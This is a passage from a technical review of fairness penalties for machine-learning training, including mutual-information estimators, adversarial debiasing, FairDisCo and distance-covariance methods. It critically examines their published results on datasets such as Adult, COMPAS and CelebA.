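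Their guarantee for the conditional version has an extra error term proportional to h², where h is the kernel bandwidth for the true outcome. With their bandwidth rule and a single outcome variable, h² is 0.16 for a batch of 128 and 0.07 for a batch of 1,024, so a batch eight times as large reduces this term by only a little more than half.

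## Mutual information as a penalty during training

A developer who penalises mutual information trains the model to minimise

L + λ I(Ŷ; S),

where L is the prediction error. The true mutual information is unknown, so every method puts an estimate in its place, and training needs one with a usable gradient. A poor estimate does more harm here than in an audit. A model can lower the penalty by depending less on the sensitive attribute, but it can also do so by moving the dependence to where the estimate misses it.

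### What λ does

The weight λ sets how much prediction loss can increase for each unit of mutual information removed. If L is the average log loss, both terms are in nats. With λ = 5, a change to the model that removes 0.001 nats of mutual information lowers the objective if it adds less than 0.005 nats of prediction loss.

Raising λ has diminishing returns, because mutual information is roughly proportional to the square of the rate gap. In the loan example, narrowing the gap from 20 to 19 percentage points removes about 0.0017 nats, while narrowing it from 2 points to 1 removes about 0.0001. Suppose the prediction loss also grows with the square of the gap's distance from its unpenalised value. Cutting the gap to a tenth of that value then takes nine times the λ that halves it, cutting it to a hundredth takes 99 times that λ, and no finite λ closes it completely.

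Song and colleagues object that a fixed λ has no interpretable relationship to a limit on unfairness, so a developer who wants a particular limit has to try many values. In their method, the developer instead sets a cap on mutual information, and λ rises during training whenever the estimate exceeds the cap. One such run replaced a search over 25 combinations of weights, and the resulting representations also kept more information about the input. However, the cap applies to the estimate, so it limits the true dependence only if the estimate is accurate.

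### Counting predictions in each group

The oldest penalty of this kind is the Prejudice Remover, which Kamishima and colleagues added to logistic regression in 2012. It averages the predicted probabilities within each group, compares those averages with the overall average, and computes mutual information from the result. It covers demographic parity for a binary decision and a binary attribute.

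MIFair (April 2026) extends the Prejudice Remover to many groups, multiclass outputs and other definitions of fairness. For each batch, it adds up the predicted probabilities in a table of groups and outputs, as described earlier, and applies the plug-in formula. Monnier and colleagues chose counting over neural estimators because it takes less computation and avoids the instability and underestimation that can occur with lower bounds.

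They tested it on the Adult data with eight groups, formed from sex, race (white or not) and relationship status (in a family or not). They used all 33,916 training records as a single batch so that it included enough people from every group. Without a penalty, mutual information was 0.0037 nats for demographic parity, 0.0029 for equal opportunity and 0.0019 for overall accuracy equality. For demographic parity, a λ of about 0.16 brought every gap in approval rates below 20 percentage points. Equal opportunity required a λ of about 13 to meet the same threshold. The gaps in accuracy were below 20 points even without a penalty.

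The starting value for demographic parity is surprisingly low. In the Adult records, the 19-point difference between men and women in the share with high incomes corresponds to about 0.026 nats of mutual information for sex alone, and adding other attributes cannot lower it. A model that fits the data well should therefore start near 0.026 or above. The low value may be due to the strong weight decay Monnier and colleagues used, which pulls predicted probabilities towards the average.

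Choosing the wrong fairness notion can do harm. Penalising only differences in accuracy reduced those differences, but it barely narrowed the gaps in approval rates and increased some violations of equal opportunity.

They also trained a network to classify hair as blond, brown or black in CelebA, a collection of face photographs. They divided people into four groups by sex and by whether they were labelled chubby. With λ = 100, mutual information fell by 96% and accuracy by 9.1%, the largest loss of accuracy at any setting. Mutual information scales with the square of the gaps, so typical gaps shrank by about 80%.

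### MIFair against a rate-gap penalty

Monnier and colleagues compared MIFair with the smoothed rate-gap penalty of Cho and colleagues, using 20 groups from the Adult data. The sum of gaps in the table compares each group's approval rate with the overall rate:

| λ as a share of its maximum | Accuracy: MIFair | Accuracy: rate-gap penalty | Sum of gaps: MIFair | Sum of gaps: rate-gap penalty | Mutual information: MIFair | Mutual information: rate-gap penalty |
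|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.6% | 84.6% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.0283 | 0.0283 |
| 50% | 83.4% | 76.0% | 0.610 | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.32 |
| 75% | 82.7% | 67.6% | 0.541 | 0.086 | 0.012 | 0.035 |
| 90% | 78.8% | 60.2% | 0.191 | 0.081 | 0.0045 | 0.0054 |

In the last row, each method does better on the quantity it penalises. MIFair is also far more accurate, but the comparison is weak. About 75% of people in the data have low incomes, so a model that always predicts "low" would be about 75% accurate, with zero mutual information and no gaps. The rate-gap penalty did worse than that in the last two rows, which suggests that its settings were badly suited to 20 groups.

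Two entries also look wrong. The rate-gap penalty's mutual information of 0.32 and sum of gaps of 0.021 cannot describe the same decisions. With a sum that small, no group's approval rate is more than 2.1 percentage points from the overall rate, so mutual information can be a few hundredths at most. MIFair's 0.029 is less clearly an error, but with the penalty at half strength, mutual information was slightly above its starting value even though the sum of gaps had nearly halved.

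### A smoothed count

Incremona, Pozzi and colleagues, in *A differentiable and uncertainty-aware mutual information regularizer for bias mitigation* (2026), also use predicted probabilities but count people differently. Before training, they estimate what share of each group has each combination of input features. Many combinations are rare, so they smooth the counts by also including the eight most similar people, weighted by how many features differ. During training, they multiply these fixed shares by the model's predicted probabilities to fill in the table of decisions and groups.

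They then repeat the calculation ten times, each time switching off a random 20% of the network, and average the results to keep the penalty from relying on one overconfident set of predictions. In their tests, more repetitions brought little further benefit.

Incremona and colleagues claim that using probabilities can only underestimate the mutual information of the final decisions, by the data-processing inequality. The inequality doesn't apply, because the probabilities contain information that the decisions lack. For example, if everyone in group A has a predicted probability of 0.6 and everyone in an equally large group B has 0.9, a lender with a cut-off of 0.5 approves everyone. The decisions then carry no information about the group, but the estimate from the probabilities is 0.063 nats. In their own data, the estimate was 20–25% below the true value where the model was least certain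 and within about 2% of it where the model was confident.

They write the loss as (1 − α)L + αI, so their α corresponds to λ = α/(1 − α). The table gives results for a small neural network on 50,000 artificial records and on the 2001 Dutch census, where the sensitive attributes were sex and age group. It uses α = 0.7 for the artificial data and 0.2 for the census, the settings they recommend, and the same two values for the adversary's weight:

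| Method | Artificial data: mutual information | Accuracy | Dutch census: mutual information | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.0229 | 79.2% | 0.0126 | 79.6% |
| Smoothed count | 0.0113 | 78.7% | 0.0097 | 77.6% |
| Adversarial network | 0.0122 | 78.5% | 0.0113 | 78.8% |
| Reweighted training data | 0.0127 | 77.1% | 0.0097 | 76.1% |
| Changing uncertain decisions afterwards | 0.0115 | 76.9% | 0.0096 | 75.9% |

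The smoothed count clearly beats reweighting the data and changing decisions afterwards, but its lead over the adversarial network is much smaller. On the census, the adversarial network reached mutual information of 0.0099 only at a weight of 0.6, where its accuracy was 77.1%. On the artificial data, the adversarial network had both lower mutual information (0.0105 against 0.0107) and higher accuracy (78.2% against 77.4%) at the strongest setting. Even at α = 0.8, the smoothed count removed only 37% of the mutual information on the census, and accuracy fell to 74.9%.

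On the artificial data, accuracy and mutual information stayed the same at every α tested from 0.2 to 0.6, then both fell at 0.7. A developer who tried only values up to 0.6 might conclude that a stronger penalty would have no further effect.

Because the researchers had generated the artificial data, they could change a person's sensitive attributes, along with the features that depend on them, and see whether the decision changed. It changed in 51% of cases without a penalty and in 44% at α = 0.7, although mutual information had halved. With a transformer instead of the small network, the share fell to 30%. Demographic parity only restricts the rates for whole groups, so a large fall in mutual information can leave many individual decisions dependent on the attribute.

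Training on 50,000 records took 47 minutes on a laptop. A genetic algorithm took almost 15 hours, but it can minimise the mutual information of the actual decisions because it needs no gradient. The smoothed count requires discrete input features and a yes-or-no decision, and the smoothing works poorly with very many features because hardly any two people are then similar.

### Training an adversary

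An adversary is a second network trained to predict a person's group from the model's output. Training alternates between two steps. The first updates the adversary's parameters to raise the average log-probability it assigns to people's actual groups. The second updates the model's parameters to improve its own predictions while making the adversary's worse.

This procedure amounts to a mutual information penalty if the adversary is optimal. Roh and colleagues proved in 2020 that H(S) plus the average log-probability such an adversary assigns to the true value of S equals I(Ŷ; S).

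On the COMPAS data, their fairness adversary alone raised the ratio of the two sexes' rates of favourable predictions from 0.47 to 0.85, with no loss of accuracy. On the Adult data, their full method raised the ratio from 0.33 to 0.83, and accuracy fell from 84.7% to 82.4%. An older covariance penalty did just as well there, with a ratio of 0.83 and 82.6% accuracy, as expected, because covariance captures all the dependence between a yes-or-no decision and membership in one of two groups. The full method did better than the covariance penalty when the researchers corrupted 10% of the training labels, because it includes another network that detects corrupted records.

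A real adversary is never perfect, so the penalty is only a lower bound on mutual information. It equals the true mutual information minus the adversary's error, and the model can reduce it by increasing that error. Suppose the adversary is a logistic regression on a single score. Training could end at the earlier example, where everyone in group A scores 0.5, half of the equally large group B scores 0.2, and the other half scores 0.8. The adversary's best prediction is then a 50% chance of belonging to B for everyone, so the penalty is zero. But the score still identifies everyone's group, which a slightly more flexible adversary could detect.

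*Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* therefore rejects adversarial training as a guarantee for representations, which others may later analyse with stronger models than the developer used. Training the adversary more doesn't reliably lower the dependence either. When Song and colleagues raised the number of adversary updates per model update from one to ten, mutual information fell from 0.10 to 0.06 on the Adult data but rose from 0.17 to 0.28 on a set of health records, close to the cap of 0.30 they had set.

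Kang and colleagues raise a practical objection as well. The estimator has to be well trained at every stage of the model's training, and a poor start may prevent the two networks from settling on a good solution. Their method, INFOFAIR, restores the part that a weak adversary misses:

I(Ŷ; S) = H(S) + E[log q(S | Ŷ)] + E[log (P(Ŷ, S) / (P(Ŷ) q(S | Ŷ)))].

Here q is the adversary's prediction. The second term is its score and the third is its average error, so the equation holds for any q. If the adversary in the loan example always predicts a 30% chance of group B, the first two terms cancel and the third is 0.0175 nats.

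The third term contains the true probabilities, which are unknown. Kang and colleagues estimate the term with a second network that tries to distinguish people's real attributes from attributes drawn from q. This makes the formula less reliant on the first network, but if the second is also too weak to find a difference, the estimated third term is zero and only the lower bound remains.

### A fast adversary for regression

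Steinberg, Reid and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information*, avoid the alternation by using an adversary simple enough to solve exactly. Their model predicts a number, such as an insurance premium, and the adversary is a least-squares classifier. Each time the model's parameters change, they

1. compute everyone's predicted number;
2. fit the classifier to predict the group from it, using a formula that gives the best weights directly;
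3. convert the classifier's outputs into positive probabilities that add up to 1;
4. use the average log-probability of people's actual groups as the penalty.

The adversary is therefore always fully trained, although it may still be too simple. For equalized odds, it also sees the true outcome.

On the Communities and Crime data, a classifier that used only the predicted number performed badly, while one that also used squares and products gave the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness of the methods compared. The second classifier would also detect the group in the example where an adversary based on the score alone fails, since group B's scores are all far from 0.5. On records of 5,000 law students, the simpler classifier was mostly adequate.

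The time needed grows in proportion to the number of people, while for the competing penalties it grew with the square of that number. Steinberg and colleagues compared their estimate with the true mutual information in 100 artificial scenarios and found it reasonable but less accurate than slower estimators. Despite its age, the method is still useful for continuous outputs, which neither MIFair nor the smoothed count handles.

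### Upper bounds on what a representation contains

A developer can train a representation to minimise an upper bound on its mutual information with the sensitive attribute. If the bound is low, the dependence must also be low, and no adversary, however strong, can extract more information about the attribute than the bound allows.

Song and colleagues (2019) get such a bound from noise. Their model turns each input X into a normal distribution and draws the representation U from it. They then measure how far these distributions are, on average, from one fixed distribution p(U) that is the same for everyone:

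I(U; S) ≤ I(U; X, S) ≤ E[D(P(U | X, S) ‖ p(U))].

If everyone's distribution equals p(U), the representation reveals nothing about anyone. But the bound limits all the information in U, including what is useful for prediction. Suppose U is a single number, normally distributed with variance 1. A guarantee of at most 0.02 nats keeps the rate gap between two equally large groups below 20 points, but it requires 96% of that variance to be noise. The representation could then provide at most 0.02 nats about whether an applicant will repay, 3% of the uncertainty about repayment in the loan example.

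For this reason, Song and colleagues add a tighter limit that relies on an adversary, but they acknowledge that it holds only if the adversary is optimal. In one of their tests on the Adult data, they capped the guaranteed bound at 10 nats. Mutual information with an attribute that has two groups cannot exceed 0.693 nats, so that cap guaranteed nothing about sex, and any protection came from the adversary.

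Gupta and colleagues (2021) try to keep the guarantee without losing the useful information. If the representation depends on S only through the input, the chain rule gives

I(U; S) = I(U; X) − I(U; X | S).

The first term on the right measures all the information the representation contains about the input, and the second measures what remains once the group is known. Information unrelated to the group appears in both terms and cancels. The method replaces the first term with the noise-based upper bound and the second with a contrastive lower bound of the InfoNCE type, so the difference is still an upper bound.

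They also replace the reward for a high I(U; Y) with a reward for a high I(U; Y | S), the information U carries about the true outcome Y among people of the same group. When Y itself depends on the group, rewarding a high I(U; Y) works against keeping I(U; S) low. They acknowledge that the new reward can favour a representation that is useful only to someone who also knows the group. In their experiments, the change made it easier to reach small rate gaps at a reasonable accuracy.

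The bound is hard to make tight for a detailed representation. A contrastive estimate that compares 128 people cannot exceed 4.85 nats, so if a representation carries 10 nats about the input, as Song and colleagues' did on the Adult data, the bound can't fall below about 5 nats, even if the representation is independent of the group.

In practice, Gupta and colleagues also gave the second term twice the weight of the first, because this worked better. Even if both terms are computed exactly, the penalty then equals I(U; S) − I(U; X | S), which is below the true mutual information. A low penalty therefore no longer guarantees a small rate gap, and a developer who wants that guarantee must bound the mutual information separately after training. Still, at a given rate gap, the method's representations of the Adult data and of a set of health records were more informative than those from adversarial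 and other earlier methods.

The 2026 penalties don't replace these methods, because the penalties control a model's own predictions, while an upper bound covers any later use of a representation. Work on such limits continues, for instance in *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025).

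## Distance covariance as a penalty during training, and direct comparisons

Physicists used distance correlation as a training penalty before fairness researchers did. In *DisCo Fever* (2020), Kasieczka and Shih trained a network to classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, while keeping its output independent of a jet's mass. If the output depends on mass, selecting the high-scoring jets distorts the mass distribution of ordinary events and can create a bump that looks like a new particle. The best earlier method trained an adversary to predict the mass from the classifier's output. Kasieczka and Shih instead added distance correlation to the loss and matched its performance with only one extra setting, the penalty weight λ. Mass plays the same role as a continuous sensitive attribute such as age.

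### FairDisCo

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Representation Learning*, offered their FairDisCo method as an alternative to penalising mutual information. An encoder network turns a person's features and sensitive attribute into a normal distribution and draws the representation U from it. A decoder then reconstructs the features from U and the attribute. Since the decoder receives the attribute separately, U doesn't need to contain it. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, pulls everyone's distribution towards a standard normal, and penalises

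V² = Σₖ πₖ²(1 − πₖ)² ∫ |p(u | S = k) − p(u | S ≠ k)|² du,

where πₖ is the share of people in group k and p is the density of the representation.

The integral has a closed form because each group's density is an average of its members' normal densities. Squaring the difference gives three averages over pairs of people:

1. the average similarity of two people in group k;
2. plus the average similarity of two people outside it;
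3. minus twice the average similarity of a person inside and a person outside.

The similarity of people i and j is the height of a normal density with variance σᵢ² + σⱼ² at the distance between their means. It is high when the encoder puts them close together.

Liu and colleagues call V² distance covariance and cite Székely and colleagues, but it is a different measure. The two agree for yes-or-no decisions and two groups. In the loan example, V² and the squared distance covariance are both 2 × 0.3² × 0.7² × (0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.0071. They differ for continuous outputs because the squared difference between densities is equivalent to a squared difference between characteristic functions with all frequencies weighted equally. Székely and colleagues' weight gives far more importance to low frequencies, which correspond to broad differences between groups.

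The two penalties therefore respond differently to distance. Suppose the representation is a single number, and each person's normal distribution is centred on their group's mean, with the same standard deviation for everyone. Once the two means are four standard deviations apart, V² has reached 98% of its maximum, so moving the groups further apart hardly changes it, whereas the true distance covariance would keep growing.

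Squared distance covariance and the FairDisCo penalty, V², also respond in opposite ways to a change of scale. Doubling every coordinate doubles the squared distance covariance but, in the eight dimensions that Liu and colleagues used, divides V² by 2⁸ = 256. A model could therefore lower the FairDisCo penalty by spreading representations out, although the pull towards a standard normal limits this. Densities are also very low in eight dimensions, so if two equally large groups are each as spread out as a standard normal, V² is at most about 0.00001, however different the groups are. This probably explains why Liu and colleagues tried penalty weights up to 10 billion.

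### What FairDisCo's theorems establish

Liu and colleagues prove that V² is zero only under independence, which is correct. They also prove that

I(U; S) ≥ (1 − ln 2) V²/τ,

where τ is an upper limit on the densities. They present this as an advantage, because V² is then a tighter bound than mutual information on the covariance between functions of U and S. But the inequality goes the wrong way for a guarantee, since a low V² is compatible with high mutual information.

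The claim about covariances has a similar weakness. Mutual information limits the covariance for any bounded functions, including every decision rule. The corresponding limit for V² involves an integral of the function over the whole space of representations. For a rule such as "approve everyone whose first coordinate is above 0.6", that integral is infinite, so the theorem gives no limit on the resulting gap in approval rates.

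A third theorem shows that near independence, mutual information is about half of a weighted version of V², in which each squared difference is divided by the local density. FairDisCo penalises the unweighted version, so this approximation doesn't apply to its penalty. In practice, however, V² had a correlation of 0.89 with a nearest-neighbour estimate of mutual information across values of λ, and both fell to zero as λ increased.

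### FairDisCo's results

On the Adult data, with sex as the attribute, the researchers trained one random forest to predict income from the representations and another to predict sex. They measured both with AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. At its fairest settings, FairDisCo had a rate gap of 0.6 percentage points and an AUC for sex of 0.503. Its AUC for income was 14.9% and 13.5% higher than those of the two best competitors at similar levels of fairness. Both competitors used penalties related to mutual information, one of them with an adversary.

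A second test used 115,143 health records to predict hospital admission, with whether a patient was over 75 as the sensitive attribute. It was less informative because admission was almost unrelated to age group, so all methods had rate gaps below 0.2 points. The estimated mutual information between admission and age group was 0.007 nats, compared with 0.025 between income and sex in the Adult data. FairDisCo still hid the age group better at a given accuracy.

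FairDisCo requires a categorical attribute and covers only demographic parity. Huang and Liu wrongly criticise it for assuming that the data are normally distributed. Its encoder is designed to draw each person's representation from a normal distribution, but the distribution of representations across a whole group can have almost any shape.

### Conditional distance covariance

Huang and Liu penalise the sample distance covariance of Székely and colleagues when the goal is demographic parity. For equalized odds they use conditional distance covariance, which compares characteristic functions among people with the same true outcome y:

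D²(Ŷ, S | Y = y) = ∫∫ |f(t, s | y) − f(t | y) f(s | y)|² w(t, s) dt ds.

The conditional version uses the same weight w as before, then averages D² over the outcomes, with weights proportional to the fourth power of the outcome's density. The result is zero only if output and attribute are independent given the outcome. In the loan example, the squared distance covariance is 0.0071, while the conditional version is zero because the lender satisfies equalized odds.

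To estimate it, they take each person in a batch in turn and give more weight to people whose true outcomes are closer to that person's. They compute a distance covariance with each set of weights and average the results.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the kernel doesn't fully separate people with different outcomes. With Huang and Liu's rule for the kernel bandwidth and a batch of 128, a person with the other outcome still gets about 4% of the weight of a person with the same outcome. If 10% of borrowers default, people who repaid make up about 29% of the total weight when the calculation is done for defaulters. Differences in repayment rates between groups can then make the estimate positive even for a lender that satisfies equalized odds. Computing distance covariance separately for defaulters and repayers would avoid this.

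Huang and Liu also adjust λ automatically. They start it at a value between 0.5 and 20 and, after each pass through the data, increase it by an amount proportional to the average penalty. The original sample formula is never negative, so λ can only rise. Because that formula is biased upwards, λ keeps rising even after the outputs have become independent of the attribute.

### Huang and Liu's results on face photographs

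The table shows results for two collections of face photographs. On CelebA the network predicted whether annotators had labelled a face "attractive", and on UTKFace it predicted age. The sensitive attribute was sex in both. The parity gap is the difference between the sexes, in percentage points, in the rate of positive predictions. The odds gap is the difference between the sexes, also in percentage points, in the rate of correct predictions, averaged over the two true outcomes. Exponential Rényi mutual information is related to mutual information and is about twice as large when dependence is weak.

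| Penalty | CelebA: accuracy | Odds gap | Parity gap | UTKFace: accuracy | Odds gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2% | 20.5 | 39.7 | 80.8% | 9.2 | 18.9 |
| Maximal correlation | 80.4% | 1.2 | 24.7 | 82.0% | 4.9 | 16.7 |
| Exponential Rényi mutual information | 80.6% | 0.5 | 24.8 | 81.0% | 2.6 | 13.6 |
| Distance covariance | 80.6% | 0.6 | 24.1 | 81.4% | 0.8 | 12.1 |
| Conditional distance covariance | 80.3% | 0.3 | 24.4 | 80.8% | 0.7 | 11.5 |

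On CelebA, the four penalties performed almost identically. On UTKFace, the two distance covariance penalties produced clearly smaller odds gaps than the other two, at similar accuracy.

The ordinary distance covariance penalty targets demographic parity, yet on CelebA it left a parity gap of 24 points while nearly closing the odds gap. The "attractive" label depends on sex, so a classifier with equal error rates still gives the two sexes different rates of positive predictions. The penalty apparently removed most of the gap that the network had added but little of the gap already in the labels. Demographic parity would have required a larger λ, which would have reduced accuracy further.

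One test used four groups, defined by sex and by whether annotators had labelled the person young. Penalizing distance covariance reduced the odds gap from 24.4 to 8.1 points but also lowered accuracy from 82.1% to 77.5%. Penalizing maximal correlation left a larger gap of 9.6 points, with a higher accuracy of 78.3%.

The distance covariance penalty added little time, as described earlier. Maximal correlation took only slightly longer than distance covariance, but on Adult, FairDisCo and exponential Rényi mutual information each took more than six times as long. On CelebA, the Rényi penalty took over six hours, compared with less than one for distance covariance. Part of FairDisCo's extra time comes from training a decoder to reconstruct the input, which is separate from its dependence measure.

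### Several attributes of different types

Lee and colleagues wanted a penalty that could handle attributes of different types at once, such as sex (two values), ethnicity (several categories) and age (a number). Adding up a separate distance covariance for each attribute would miss fairness gerrymandering, where a model is fair on each attribute separately but unfair to groups defined by a combination of them, so they tested two alternatives.

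The first is joint distance covariance, which Chakraborty and Zhang introduced in 2019. For two attributes it is

JdCov² = dCov²(Ŷ, S₁) + dCov²(Ŷ, S₂) + dCov²(S₁, S₂) + ζ,

where ζ measures dependence that involves all three variables. For the classifier that favours only Black men and white women, the first three terms are zero and ζ is 0.125.

Lee and colleagues propose the second penalty, concatenated distance covariance. It puts all of a person's attributes into one vector and computes the ordinary distance covariance between that vector and the output. They prove that this equals the sum of the separate distance covariances plus a term for the attributes in combination. Both penalties use bias-corrected estimates.

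The joint version also measures how the attributes depend on one another. In the COMPAS data, for example, age differs strongly between ethnic groups. The model can't change that relationship, so the penalty never reaches zero. Lee and colleagues argue that training becomes unstable when λ is large, because the penalty includes terms that training cannot remove. The concatenated version doesn't measure dependence among the attributes, so it can reach zero.

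Their explanation is probably incomplete. Each term that includes the output is an average of products of centred distances, with one factor for each variable. If the output is independent of all the attributes together, its factor averages to zero on its own, so the whole term is zero. The remaining terms depend only on the attributes, so they add a constant that doesn't affect the gradient. With unlimited data, the joint penalty would therefore still guide the model to independence. The instability more likely comes from estimating more terms from a limited sample.

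### The COMPAS experiment

Lee and colleagues trained a network on about 5,000 COMPAS records to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The sensitive attributes, which the network also received as inputs, were sex, four ethnic categories and age in years. The table shows validation results for the concatenated penalty, averaged over ten runs. The error score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

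| λ | Penalty | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Share of variance between groups | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0133 | 0.194 | 34% | 0.2152 |
| 10 | 0.0008 | 0.050 | 22% | 0.2169 |
| 20 | 0.0005 | 0.032 | 17% | 0.2193 |
| 40 | 0.0004 | 0.024 | 12% | 0.2215 |
| 80 | 0.0004 | 0.021 | 9% | 0.2239 |

At the first step, λ = 10, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the groups' predictions falls by three-quarters, and the model loses only about 5% of its advantage over always predicting 50%. At λ = 80, the model loses 25% of that advantage.

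The penalty is a poor guide to how much predictions still depend on the sensitive attribute. At λ = 20, the penalty is only 0.0005, but 17% of the variance in predictions still lies between groups. Raising λ from 20 to 80 barely changes the penalty but nearly halves that share. Lee and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence to choose λ. A developer who watched only the penalty would probably stop raising λ too early.

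The joint penalty was only slightly unstable. Its Jensen–Shannon divergence rose from 0.0191 at λ = 40 to 0.0196 at λ = 80, while its error score kept rising. At low λ on this dataset, the joint penalty had a lower error score than the concatenated penalty when λ was chosen to give the same divergence.

On held-out test data, the concatenated penalty at λ = 25 reduced the divergence from 0.188 to 0.030 and accuracy from 66.3% to 63.2%. The joint penalty at λ = 10 reached about the same divergence with 64.6% accuracy. Statistical tests still clearly rejected independence for both models. The remaining differences were largest among the very young and the old, where some groups were tiny. Only 71 people in the training data were over 65, and five of them were men in the "other" ethnic category.

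### The motor insurance experiment

The second experiment used 100,000 motor insurance policies from 2009 and 2010. The network predicted how many claims for damage to other people's property each policyholder would make. The sensitive attributes were sex and region, with ten regions in the data. Region was included because it can stand in for race or income. The network received neither attribute as an input. The two attributes were unrelated, so the joint penalty should have worked well.

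Here are the results on test data, with λ = 40 for the concatenated penalty and λ = 30 for the joint one. Poisson deviance is a standard measure of error for counts, and lower is better.

| Penalty | Poisson deviance | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Share of variance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5450 | 0.0282 | 8.1% |
| Concatenated | 0.5494 | 0.0018 | 0.6% |
| Joint | 0.5538 | 0.0015 | 0.6% |

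Both penalties removed over 90% of the differences between groups and increased the deviance by less than 2%. Before the penalty, one region stood out for its many high predictions, which matched its higher claim rate. Premiums based on the penalised predictions would therefore make policyholders elsewhere pay part of that region's costs. Lee and colleagues also warn that the penalised model may predict the wrong total number of claims, so an insurer should correct the overall level afterwards.

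At equal divergence on the validation data, training with the concatenated penalty gave higher accuracy than training with the joint penalty. The joint penalty therefore did better on COMPAS, where the attributes are related, and worse on the insurance data, where they aren't. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the argument about instability, although Lee and colleagues' recommendation of the concatenated version for large λ still holds.

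In this experiment, the penalty also tracked the share of variance between groups more closely. On the validation data at λ = 40, the concatenated penalty fell by 95% and that share fell by 94%.

### Lowering the penalty by squeezing scores together

A model can lower distance covariance without treating the groups any more alike. Moving every prediction halfway to the overall average halves all distances between outputs, which halves the squared distance covariance. The predictions stay in the same order, so a lender that approves the top quarter of applicants would make the same decisions. A model that gives everyone the same prediction has a penalty of zero but is useless. Lee and colleagues track accuracy alongside fairness partly to avoid such models.

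Some squeezing always pays. Suppose L is the average squared error and the predictions are calibrated, meaning that among people with a prediction of 0.6, 60% have the outcome. Moving every prediction a fraction q of the way to the average adds q² Var(Ŷ) to the error and takes λq dCov² off the penalty. For small q the saving exceeds the cost, and the best value is

q = λ dCov² / (2 Var(Ŷ)).

The four applicants have scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the first two belong to one group and the last two to the other. Their squared distance covariance is 0.075 and the variance of their scores is 0.05. If the model can only squeeze the scores, λ = 0.2 gives q = 0.15. The scores become 0.755, 0.585, 0.415 and 0.245, and everyone's group can still be identified from them.

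Squeezing predictions toward the average can't explain most of the COMPAS result. If squeezing alone had reduced the penalty by 94% at λ = 10, the predictions would have moved 94% of the way to the average, and the error score would have been close to 0.25 instead of 0.2169. The low weight distance covariance gives small groups is probably a bigger reason that so much variance between groups remained.

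Squeezing the predictions together does not lower distance correlation, because it reduces the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Normalising also makes values of λ more comparable across datasets. But distance correlation ignores how large the differences in scores are, so it suits decisions that depend on people's ranking better than it suits prices, where smaller differences are a real improvement. When all the predictions are nearly equal, the denominator is also close to zero, so small changes in the model can change the penalty sharply.

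Other penalties have the same weakness. MIFair estimates mutual information from average predicted probabilities, so halving every prediction's distance from the average reduces the estimate to roughly a quarter of its original value.

Yezi Liu and colleagues argue that their Cauchy–Schwarz divergence is less sensitive to scale because its formula divides by the size of each group's density. But if the kernel bandwidth σ is fixed, squeezing the scores together still lowers the divergence. If everyone in one group scores a and everyone in the other scores b, the estimated divergence is (a − b)²/σ², so halving the gap between the scores cuts it to a quarter. It would stay the same only if the bandwidth shrank in proportion to the gap.

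### The comparison on Adult

The most direct comparison of dependence measures is in an appendix to the Cauchy–Schwarz paper. Yezi Liu and colleagues trained the same network on the Adult data with different penalties, using sex as the sensitive attribute. The table combines the appendix results with their main results. The opportunity gap is the difference between the sexes in the rate of correct predictions among high-income people. Both gaps are in percentage points.

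| Penalty | Accuracy | AUC | Parity gap | Opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 0.908 | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| Rate gap | 82.4% | 0.869 | 1.3 | 20.2 |
| Mutual information (Prejudice Remover) | 81.8% | 0.854 | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| Distance covariance | 82.3% | 0.854 | 4.8 | 12.4 |
| Maximal correlation | 80.1% | 0.842 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| HSIC | 82.9% | 0.873 | 2.7 | 18.5 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz divergence | 83.3% | 0.902 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

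Of the penalties, mutual information left the smallest parity gap and distance covariance left the largest. Four penalties widened the opportunity gap compared with using no penalty, which is a known risk of equalising approval rates when the true outcomes differ between groups. The Cauchy–Schwarz penalty gave the highest accuracy of the penalised models and by far the smallest opportunity gap.

Yezi Liu and colleagues suggest that distance covariance did poorly because average distances between pairs of people are less closely related to rate gaps than a comparison of densities is. Theory gives this little support, because distance covariance between two groups is itself a summary of rate gaps, as shown earlier. A simpler explanation is that λ was too low. The distance covariance model was more accurate than the mutual information model, so a larger λ might have given the two models the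 same accuracy and similar parity gaps. The table can't settle this because it has only one setting for each method.

The mutual information result is also limited, because the comparison uses the Prejudice Remover in place of a penalty based on a differentiable estimate of mutual information. The appendix describes that penalty but gives no results for it. In another appendix table, an adversarial network, which is in theory also a mutual information penalty, left an average parity gap of 16.3 points, about the same as with no penalty. The standard deviation between runs was 7.5 points, so the adversary probably failed to train properly in some of them.

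### Whether the tuning was equal

Yezi Liu and colleagues state that they used the same tuning procedure for every penalty, but their list of the λ values they tried doesn't confirm this. They list 15 values for the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty, from 0.000001 to 150, and 15 for HSIC, but only eight for the Prejudice Remover, from 0.05 to 1. They list none for distance covariance or maximal correlation, the two measures they added in the appendix. Distance covariance is especially sensitive to the choice of λ because its size depends on the units of the output.

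Some of the published numbers also conflict. For the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty with a Gaussian kernel and a bandwidth of 1, one table lists an accuracy of 84.7% and another lists 24.8%. The second table also includes a bandwidth of 10, which the paper describes as a moderate value like those used in the main experiments. The parity gap at that setting was 20.3 points, larger than with no penalty, compared with 2.4 points in the main results. In the distance covariance row, the standard deviations of the two gaps (1.67 and 1.44) match those for an unrelated method in another table, which may be a copying error. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about any of the measures.

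### No consistent winner

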